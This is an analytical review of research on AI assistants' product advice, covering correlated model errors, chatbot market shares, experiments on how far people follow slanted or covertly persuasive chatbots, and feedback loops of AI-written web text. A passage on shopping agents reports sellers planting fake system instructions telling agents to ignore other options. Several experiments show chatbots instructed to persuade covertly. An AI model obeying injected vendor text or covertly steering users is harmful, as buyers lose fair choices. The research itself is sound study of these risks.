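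| Firms using the algorithm | Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40.6% |
| One | 44.4% with the algorithm, 39.1% without |
| Both | 40.0% |

One firm gains by adopting the algorithm first, and its competitor then gains by copying it, but both end up slightly worse off than when neither used it. When the firms evaluate candidates separately, the second firm to hire may still recognize an excellent candidate whom the first missed, but when they share the algorithm's ranking, a candidate ranked last gets no second chance. The problem disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect one would always get the excellent candidate hired.

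The theorem doesn't apply directly to backup software, because one firm's purchase of product A doesn't stop the next firm from buying it. But when firms share the same advice, they still lose the independent second opinion that might catch a mistake. If every firm buys A on that advice and A has a fault that appears only on large servers, they all have the fault at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, makes a similar point: a suggestion that looks harmless on its own can create a risk when many people adopt it. The study also found that the assistants made code more uniform in style but left overall approaches to a problem diverse, so the degree of sameness depends on what is compared.

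Vendors are in the position of the job candidates. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what happens when the same people are rejected everywhere, which they call outcome homogenization. They measure it as

H = P(rejected by everyone) / (product of the separate rejection rates).

If three assistants each ignore half of all backup vendors, and each assistant's half is chosen independently, one vendor in eight will be missing from all three. If all three ignore the same half, one vendor in two will be missing from all three, which is four times as many (H = 0.5 / 0.125 = 4).

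In experiments that counted each misclassification of a person as a rejection, models that shared training data rejected the same people more often than expected from their error rates alone. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to different tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how it was adapted. The leading assistants' training data probably overlaps heavily, because so much of it comes from the public web.

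In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan have since argued that the critics overstate the danger. They doubt that a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they find the remaining objections real but not decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Both papers give reasons to accept a good shared adviser, but weaker reasons to accept one whose errors favor whoever published the most.

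### How often different models make the same mistake

Competition between AI companies protects buyers only if the companies' models err in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

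They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may simply have been unsuitable.

A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, had less negative results. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, because those models were accurate enough to outweigh their correlated errors. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, but the applicants hired in that case got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

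Newer models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 mathematics problems wrong, which was 5.2% of the set, though the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%, so checking models two at a time understates how often they all fail. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors correlated almost as strongly between models from different companies (0.46) as between models from the same company (0.53).

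When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably pick out the correct answer.

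Product advice usually has no answer key, unlike mathematics and law. Forecasting is a closer comparison because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older GPT, Claude and Gemini models to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes Spiro already knew. Their errors correlated at 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

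The correlation alone does not prove a shared misconception. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events would surprise them both. The lean toward "yes" is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro found no sign that this lean had spread to the human forecasters on the same website, but the test was too weak to rule out a small effect. Experienced forecasters are also probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

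### How many people ask the same few assistants

OpenAI product lead Adam Fry said ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users, up from one billion two months earlier (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). He also said its search-like queries equal about a fifth of Google's search volume, but OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). Google's Gemini had passed 750 million monthly users by February (Fortune, 2026).

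Suppose one ChatGPT user in a hundred asks about one purchase a month, which makes 12 million purchases. With the same reliance rate of one half and the same 2-point tilt, 120,000 of those purchases would change each month. Nobody has measured a tilt of that size across all products, so the figure shows only what a small tilt could do at this scale.

The market is concentrated, but less so than it was. In October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, according to estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Two of these visits picked at random would have gone to the same chatbot about 40% of the time. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, shows ChatGPT's share falling from about 76% to 53% in a year.

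Each chatbot's share of use depends heavily on how it is measured. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts how often chatbots send people to other websites, and ChatGPT still had 76.85% of these referrals in April, while Gemini had only 9%. Counts of visits to chatbot websites also leave out mobile apps and Google's AI Overviews.

### Recommendations that change and still lean

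The arithmetic so far assumes that an assistant tells everyone the same thing. An audit from September 2026 shows that real assistants are much less consistent. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 questions about physical products that people had asked chatbots. From the Netherlands, they put each question three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search on their consumer websites, and also to OpenAI's and Google's interfaces for software developers (APIs).

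When researchers repeated a question, on average 17.8% of the products named in two ChatGPT answers appeared in both, compared with 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. At 17.8%, two lists of five products have only one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

The sources varied even more between companies. For the same question, the ChatGPT and Gemini websites shared an average of only 5.4% of the domains they displayed, and shared none in 76.7% of comparisons. Despite this inconsistency, ChatGPT did not sound uncertain. It stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

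This contradicts the simplest worry about scale, that millions of people receive the same recommendation, but answers can vary a lot and still share a bias. Suppose there are twenty equally good backup products, ten from vendors that publish a great deal and ten from vendors that publish little. For each buyer, an assistant lists four random products from the first ten and one from the others. Two such lists overlap by about 20% on average, close to what the audit found for ChatGPT. Yet the vendors that publish a great deal get 80% of the recommendations instead of 50%.

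Random variation only affects which of the favored products a particular buyer sees. An auditor who checks only whether the answers repeat would therefore miss the bias, and should instead count how often each type of vendor appears.

Different domains also don't guarantee independent information. If ChatGPT cites one reseller's page about the forty-minute restore and Gemini cites another's, the domains differ, but both answers rely on the vendor's single test. The audit compared web addresses and did not trace where the claims on the pages came from. It used a language model to sort the domains by type, and the researchers checked its labels only informally. Editorial and review sites made up 56.7% of the domains ChatGPT displayed, 45.2% of those Gemini displayed, and 25.4% of those in AI Overviews, where retailers and manufacturers together made up 33.9%.

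In the audit, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12.0% of their domains when given the same question moments apart, and the API displayed more manufacturers' sites. A researcher who collects 4,900 answers through the API to detect a small tilt may therefore be measuring a different tilt from the one consumers get.

Variety among assistants helps more when they lean in different directions. They don't seem to do so on brand popularity, since Monaco and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all favored well-known names. Their leanings toward particular vendors might differ more. Suppose ChatGPT leans 2 points toward A, Gemini and Claude lean 2 points toward B, and purchases follow the October shares of web visits. The net lean toward A is then 2 × (0.566 − 0.247 − 0.117), or about 0.4 points, and vendor A gains about 2,000 sales per million purchases instead of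 10,000. But about 9,300 buyers still end up with a different product than they would have bought with fair advice. The sales B gains through Gemini and Claude offset some of those it loses through ChatGPT, but they don't help the buyers whom ChatGPT steered to A.

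## How far people follow a slanted answer

The estimate of 10,000 changed purchases per million assumed that half of the buyers who would have chosen differently follow the assistant. In experiments where people ask a system for a choice and get one, this reliance rate ranges from about a fifth to about four fifths. It is much lower when a chatbot inserts an opinion into a conversation about something else.

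Most experiments report how many people chose an option with and without advice. The reliance rate is then roughly

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the share who choose the option unaided and p₁ is the share who choose it when the system recommends it. If 40% of buyers would pick product A unaided and 70% pick it on the assistant's advice, 30 of the 60 who wanted something else have switched, so the rate is one half. If the advice also puts some people off A, the true rate is higher.

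### Copied hiring recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided.

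For well-paid jobs, people who saw no advice chose mostly White candidates 49.3% of the time. This rose to 90.4% when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9.3% when it recommended none. Both shifts were about 81% of the largest possible. People who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them. When the system recommended no White candidates for these jobs, this group chose mostly White candidates about 45 percentage points less often than without advice.

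With moderate bias, the participants' choices matched the system's almost exactly, at 75% against about 74%. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* concludes that people pushed back only when the bias was extreme, but that explanation isn't necessary. If 81% of people follow the advice and the rest choose as they would have anyway, 90% of choices would match those of a completely one-sided system without anyone becoming more suspicious.

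Participants lost nothing by following the advice, because the candidates were equally good and the hiring wasn't real. In many choices between backup products, the options are also about equally good, but a buyer who needs to protect their own files may spend more than four minutes deciding.

### Books that a chatbot promoted

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a shopping experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalog of 5,495. They used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a shopper choosing at random would take a sponsored book 20% of the time.

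| How the shopper chose | Took a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a shopper named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of shoppers noticed any bias in the chatbot told to persuade, and 14.6% in the covert one. The warning and labels helped shoppers identify the promoted books. Sales of those books also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

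Compared with the neutral chatbot, the reliance rate was 47% for the persuasive chatbot, close to the assumed one half, and 19% for the covert one. With a million purchases and a tilt of 2 percentage points, the covert chatbot's rate would give 3,800 changed purchases, and the rate from the hiring experiment would give 16,200.

An assistant with a skew from its training data has no instruction to sell anything, but it may still write like the persuasive chatbot rather than the neutral one, which had little effect. Much of the persuasion consisted of neglecting the alternatives. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, while other books got flat summaries or added warnings. Flat summaries and warnings were the two habits most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, although Salvi and colleagues did not vary them separately and can't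 say that they caused the choice. A model trained on fourteen pages about one backup product and one page about another might well write about them just as unevenly.

Shoppers who had faced persuasion also seemed about as content with their books as the others. When offered a dollar instead, between 30% and 39% of shoppers kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Few would have complained, so complaints are a poor way to discover a slant. But the books cost at most $10, so the experiment can't show whether people would be as easy to steer toward a three-year contract.

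### Emphasis and drift

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, now long outdated, instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

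All three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized fairness. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased version recognized the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognizing the bias gave some protection.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured reliance more directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw another answer, and could then change their own. The researchers varied where that answer came from and what they told participants about it. The table shows how often people switched when the two answers differed.

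| Real source | Described as AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People's belief that they were dealing with AI mattered more than the answers themselves. This may be reasonable if they expect software to be better at the task, but it could also make a vendor's claim more convincing when an assistant repeats it.

The AI in this experiment leaned toward "sad", and its users gradually came to do the same. Before they worked with it, they called 49.9% of the groups sad. In the last part of the experiment, they called 61.4% sad before seeing the AI's answer. The reliance rate does not measure this effect, because it counts only the answers people switch after seeing the advice. The change took hundreds of judgments, so it is a greater concern for a purchasing manager who consults an assistant daily than for someone who buys backup software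 every few years.

Relying on an algorithm can also help people. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

### One answer, few clicks

A buyer could protect herself by reading the sources. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a medical commentary, argues that a list of search results at least lets people compare sources before deciding whom to trust, while a chatbot merges everything into one fluent account. Click data support part of this argument.

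*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed Americans' browsing from spring 2025. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They "very rarely" clicked the sources cited in the Overview. The comparison is observational, and Overviews may appear mainly for questions that need less reading.

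Experiments suggest that Overviews cause much of the difference. In *Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 40%* (2026), the software vendor RevScope describes a randomized experiment in which researchers hid Overviews from some desktop users in the United States and found that Overviews reduced clicks by 40%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, in which Agarwal and Sen found substantially fewer clicks on ordinary results. Overviews have spread since the browsing data were collected. According to RevScope, they appeared for 5.9% of the search terms in one large American panel in September 2024 and for 61.4% in August 2026.

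The clicks that websites lose to AI summaries do not seem to be idle ones. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports an experiment in which visitors spent about as long on a website, and returned to searching about as often, whether or not they had seen a summary.

Google has only recently started showing website owners how often people click through from its AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, describes early reports that range from lower click-through rates than ordinary search to higher ones. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, checked ten sites and found a combined rate below half that of web search. These rates measure clicks per appearance of a site, so they understate how many people open at least one source. If an answer has nine links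 and 1% of readers click each one, up to 9% of readers open a source.

Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, reports that people who use Overviews daily click sources at a rate of 50%, compared with 14% for occasional users. These rates are hard to reconcile with the description of clicks as happening "very rarely", unless the two measure different things, such as the share of people who sometimes click and the share of visits that include a click.

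Even a buyer who opens the source may find the vendor's own comparison page. Checking reduces reliance on a slanted answer only if the page includes something the answer left out.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments gave people a task and a system to help with it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and found far less influence.

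Researchers built an assistant similar to the commercial ones and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks with an ordinary version, one group got a version that argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point change could be due to chance, though the effect on a broader three-question scale was only just statistically significant. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

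Part of this tenfold gap arose because many people never encountered the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Dividing the effect by the increase in exposure,

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067,

gives the effect on those who received the argument because they were in that group. (Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from unrounded figures.) Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two, and a factor of about five remains. A passing mention is probably a weak argument. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more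 persuaded.

Users of the altered assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it, which would discourage a company from trying harder to persuade users covertly.

These results help explain why AI can be highly persuasive in studies but may have little influence outside them. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI is this persuasive outside studies, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, doubts that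 its persuasiveness translates easily into real influence. People seldom give chatbots the opportunity to persuade them. In one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for.

### Are buyers easier to move than voters?

The backup buyer asks for a recommendation herself, so she doesn't come across the slant by chance, and it fills the whole answer instead of 54 words. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore better evidence about a company that wants to insert its opinions than about an assistant that answers a question from skewed sources. They note that biased sources could have larger effects than their instruction did.

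Buyers may also be easier to move because they have no firm view. In a standard model of learning, a person combines her own estimate with the advice and moves toward the advice by the fraction

k = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the uncertainty of her own estimate and a is the uncertainty she attributes to the advice, both as standard deviations. Suppose the assistant says that a restore takes 40 minutes, and she trusts this to within 10. If she had guessed 60 minutes, give or take 30, then k is 0.9 and her new estimate is 42. A technician who has timed such restores and is sure of 60 to within 5 minutes has a k of 0.2 and moves only to 56.

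The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. An article on Brewminate describes experiments in which chatbots moved American voters' ratings of presidential candidates by about 2 to 4 points, but their opinions on legalizing psychedelics by 10 to 14. This gap seems to reflect firmer views on the candidates than on psychedelics. But chatbots also moved ratings of candidates in Canada and Poland by about 10 points, and voters there presumably had views on their candidates too.

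*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Talking to a chatbot substantially raised or lowered their belief, depending on the chatbot's instructions, and a later correction reversed the increase. This shows that a chatbot can mislead uncertain people on a factual question, but the study had no comparison group of people with firm views.

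Comparisons within a single study give the idea less support. Fisher and colleagues got the same results when they looked only at people who knew nothing about the topic beforehand. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion worked no better on people with weaker opinions. The open conversation may have worked better on them, but that result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. They chose basic income as the topic because few Americans hold strong views on it, yet the covert effect was still tiny.

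The better-supported difference is therefore that buyers ask the assistant to choose, while voters seldom do. None of these experiments asked the same people a product question and a political question in the same way, so the separate effect of having no firm view remains uncertain. Buyers can also check answers in ways that voters can't. For example, a small firm that runs a trial restore before paying relies on the assistant only for the shortlist.

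### When an agent decides

Sometimes a buyer tells an AI agent to choose a backup service and pay for it, and never sees a recommendation. The reliance rate for that purchase is 1, so a tilt of 2 percentage points changes 20,000 purchases in a million, instead of the 10,000 it would change at a rate of 0.5. The buyer also gets the full benefit when the agent chooses well, for example by using restore tests.

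Many firms will want a person to approve at least some purchases. The reliance rate then becomes

1 − v × c

where v is the share of purchases that someone reviews, and c is how often a reviewer who would have chosen differently overrules the agent. In the hiring experiment, about 19% of such people stuck to their own choice. If reviewers behaved similarly and looked at one purchase in five, the rate would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.19, or about 96%. Reviewing every purchase would lower it only to 81%. Approval protects the firm mainly when reviewers have information of their own, such as a test result, and the time to use it.

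It is unclear how common full delegation is. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, and industry forecasts that shopping by agents could bring in up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030. But a purchase can count as "assisted" when the person only asked for a comparison, and the industry forecasts may be optimistic.

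Sellers can also target agents with text that would not persuade people. Tang and colleagues tested shopping agents with familiar sales phrases such as "Only 1 left in stock" and with fake system instructions to ignore all other options. One product description called the item a "Mandatory Selection for Smart Shopping Agents". A human shopper would probably dismiss this claim, but a person who has delegated the purchase never reads it.

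In programming, people may delegate a choice without realizing it. Someone who asks a coding agent to add nightly backups to an application may get working code that stores the files with a particular company. She will probably test whether the backups run, but she may not compare storage providers, because she never asked which one to use. The model's bias toward certain providers then determines which one she uses. This choice is also harder to undo than a bad recommendation. After a year, other parts of the application may depend on that service, and moving the stored files to a competitor takes time and money.

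## When model output becomes source material

A skew in a model's answers can become part of the source material for later answers. Suppose a reseller asks an assistant which backup products are best, has it turn the answer into an article, and posts the article on its website. A buyer's assistant may find the page in a search that afternoon. A crawler may also save the page, and a model released next year may learn from it.

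### A simple model of the loop

Suppose each new model trains on a mix of text by people and text by the previous model. The bias in the next model's training data is then

b_next = (1 − s) × b₀ + s × g × b_now

where b₀ is the bias in the text by people, b_now is the bias in the current model's training data, and s is the share of machine-made text in the new mix. The gain, g, is the bias in the text a model writes divided by the bias in the data it learned from. If s × g is below 1, the bias settles at

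b₀ × (1 − s) / (1 − s × g).

If two backup products, A and B, are equally good but 60% of the comparisons written by people favor A, b₀ is 10 percentage points. With s = 0.3 and g = 1.2, the bias rises to 10.6 points after one round and 10.8 after two, and settles at 10.9. With s = 0.6 and g = 1.5, it eventually settles at 40 points, but is still just under 30 after ten rounds. Once s × g reaches 1, the bias grows without limit in the formula. In reality it would stop at 50 points, when every page favors A.

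In this model, machine-written text increases bias only if it is more biased than the text it came from. When g = 1, the bias stays at 10 points regardless of how much of the mix is machine-written. When g is below 1, the bias shrinks.

The gain is also unlikely to stay constant. In the earlier example of sampling at a temperature of 0.5, a skew of 20 points became 34, a gain of 1.7. Running 34 points through the same step gives about 47, a gain of only 1.4, because the skew has less room to grow.

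### Losing rare content

Research on this loop began with the worry that models would forget unusual things, rather than with bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trace the idea to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models drift increasingly far from the original data. This drift, called model collapse, begins with the loss of improbable content.

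Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one page in 100 about a backup product warns that it fails on very large servers, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 new pages. The probability that none contains the warning is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on those pages, the warning is missing from its training data and from that of every later model trained the same way. A larger batch would probably preserve this warning but could still lose a rarer one.

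The outcome is much milder when developers keep the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding synthetic text to the real data, instead of replacing it, can prevent or weaken the collapse. The formula shows roughly why. Even if models never repeated the warning (g = 0), the warning would keep a fraction 1 − s of its original frequency, because the pages on which customers wrote it would still be in the training data.

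Developers of commercial models have no reason to throw away the older web, so their situation is closer to the milder experiment. But the protection covers only text they can still get. A new fault that customers describe on a site that blocks crawlers may never enter the training data.

### Bias over several generations

Proskurina and colleagues tested whether bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, then had it write new biographies and trained it on those. They repeated this for five rounds. Their main score averages the squared differences between men and women in how often the model identifies their profession correctly, so a higher score means a larger gap.

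| How the model wrote and trained | Before | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing real openings, same model trained further | 13.18 | 15.84 | 19.38 |
| Imitating three real examples, same model trained further | 13.18 | 16.36 | 13.45 |
| Completing real openings, fresh start each round | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.92 |
| Imitating three real examples, fresh start each round | 13.18 | 16.39 | 18.90 |

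The gap widened in all four versions after one round but did not keep growing in all of them. In the second, it peaked at 18.82 and then fell almost to where it began, while the model got worse at identifying professions. In the third, nearly all the growth came in the first round, which looks more like a bias settling at a higher level than one that compounds.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text. However, more and more of that text was the model's own output, which is easier to predict. The first version's score on MMLU's exam questions also fell from 42% to 32% over the same five rounds. After the start, the training data contained no complete biographies written by people, although each biography the model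 completed began with 30 tokens of human text.

A broader set of experiments found little growth. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, pessimism about Nvidia shares or superstitious optimism. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) They trained each generation on text from the one before, and had another model score the trait's strength on a 100-point scale. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth generation or later.

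When the models wrote free-form documents, the setup closest to web text, this happened in only 12 of 270 runs. The effect was also fragile. In two clear cases, a trait grew when each generation wrote 30 documents but held steady or faded when it wrote 50. Models whose traits did grow tended to become incoherent, which a reader or a quality filter would probably notice. One superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

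Traits grew much more reliably under DPO, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. Roe and colleagues treated each model's latest answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected, then trained the same model further. This setup represents users who keep preferring the newest version. When they restarted from the original model each time, most of the growth disappeared. The strongest growth in the biography experiment also came from training the same model further.

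A company that repeatedly updates one assistant on its users' ratings therefore seems to run a greater risk than one that trains a new model on a web containing some of the old model's text. But commercial development combines the two. A new model learns from the web, post-training may then sharpen its preferences, and its answers go back to the web. Retraining on documents alone might have a gain close to 1 while the whole cycle has a higher gain, but none of these experiments ran the whole cycle.

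Results on political bias are also mixed. According to Roe and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Wang and others found that political bias grew over successive rounds in GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied small models trained on political tweets, in chains of up to 20 generations. Its results suggest two tendencies, one towards neutral content and one towards left-wing content. The tendency towards neutral content would weaken a partisan lean in the original tweets, while the other could strengthen a left-wing lean or reverse a right-wing one.

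The formula leaves out any bias that models add themselves. If models added 2 points towards A in every round, with s = 0.3 and g = 1, training data that began as perfectly balanced human text would end up with a bias of 0.3 × 2 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.9 points, and cleaning the original data would not remove it.

### How much of the web models have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026. Hardly any of the pages contained AI-generated text before 2022, but nearly 25% did by August 2026. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and much higher on .com addresses than on .gov and .edu ones. AI text was most common on the pages least connected to the rest of the web and least common on the best connected.

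If a quarter of the training text came from models, a gain of 1.2 would raise the original bias by 7%, and a gain of 1.7 would raise it by 30%. The bias would grow without limit only at a gain of 4 or more. But 25% is a share of pages, some with only a little AI text, and a training corpus is not a random sample of the web. A crawler that follows links may miss many isolated pages. A filter such as DCLM-fasttext, which favors text resembling conversations with GPT-4, could have the opposite effect and keep more machine-made text than human text.

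The share of AI text can also be far higher for one subject than for the web as a whole. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites estimates that AI helped write about 9% of American newspaper articles and up to 24% of corporate press releases, and that it mainly wrote about half of new English web articles. Madler, who works for Sitefire, also states that AI text is most common on the commercial web, which includes company blogs. The study doesn't measure this. The gap between .com and .gov addresses fits the claim, but .com also covers newspapers and hobby sites.

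The formula may describe the wrong process for company blogs. It applies when machine-made text carries the model's own bias, but a vendor that orders an article tells the model which product to promote. A model with no preference between products A and B will praise A if A's vendor gives the instructions. Madler had five models write 11,250 posts from briefs based on real company posts, and the briefs named the company and what it sold.

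Suppose that every machine-written comparison favors the vendor that ordered it, and that A's vendor orders twice as many as B's. Two thirds of these pages then favor A, a bias of about 17 points. If they make up 30% of the mix, the total bias rises from 10 points to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 17, or about 12. It stays there in later rounds, because the vendors' instructions don't depend on earlier models' output. Here AI is mostly a cheaper way to publish marketing. It could reduce the bias if it lets B's vendor, which could never afford a large marketing department, publish as much as A's.

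Madler's results suggest a different kind of loss, because the machine-written posts tended to share a structure, making the same points in the same order with the same evidence, while the human posts were more unusual. Fifty vendors might therefore publish comparisons that praise different products but leave out the same awkward questions.

### AI-written pages among the cited sources

AI-generated text can reach a model's answers without any training, when the model retrieves web pages that contain it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected the pages the assistants cited. Of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, the detection program Pangram classified 3,056, or about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity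 and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

These figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because the researchers assumed that all 105 articles were AI-written, and cited pages may be easier or harder to classify than news.

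About 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most cited websites. Readers would have had trouble recognizing them as AI-generated, as Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that AI had helped write them. An exception was the site factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool" that supplied 28 of the AI-generated pages, so an assistant that cites it is passing on another AI system's answer.

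A page written by AI can still be accurate, and some of those cited were on government agency websites or in a government archive of medical research. The audit did not test whether the AI-written pages were less reliable than the others, and it included no product questions. The share of AI-written pages could well be higher for questions about backup software, since vendors publish so many of the relevant pages.

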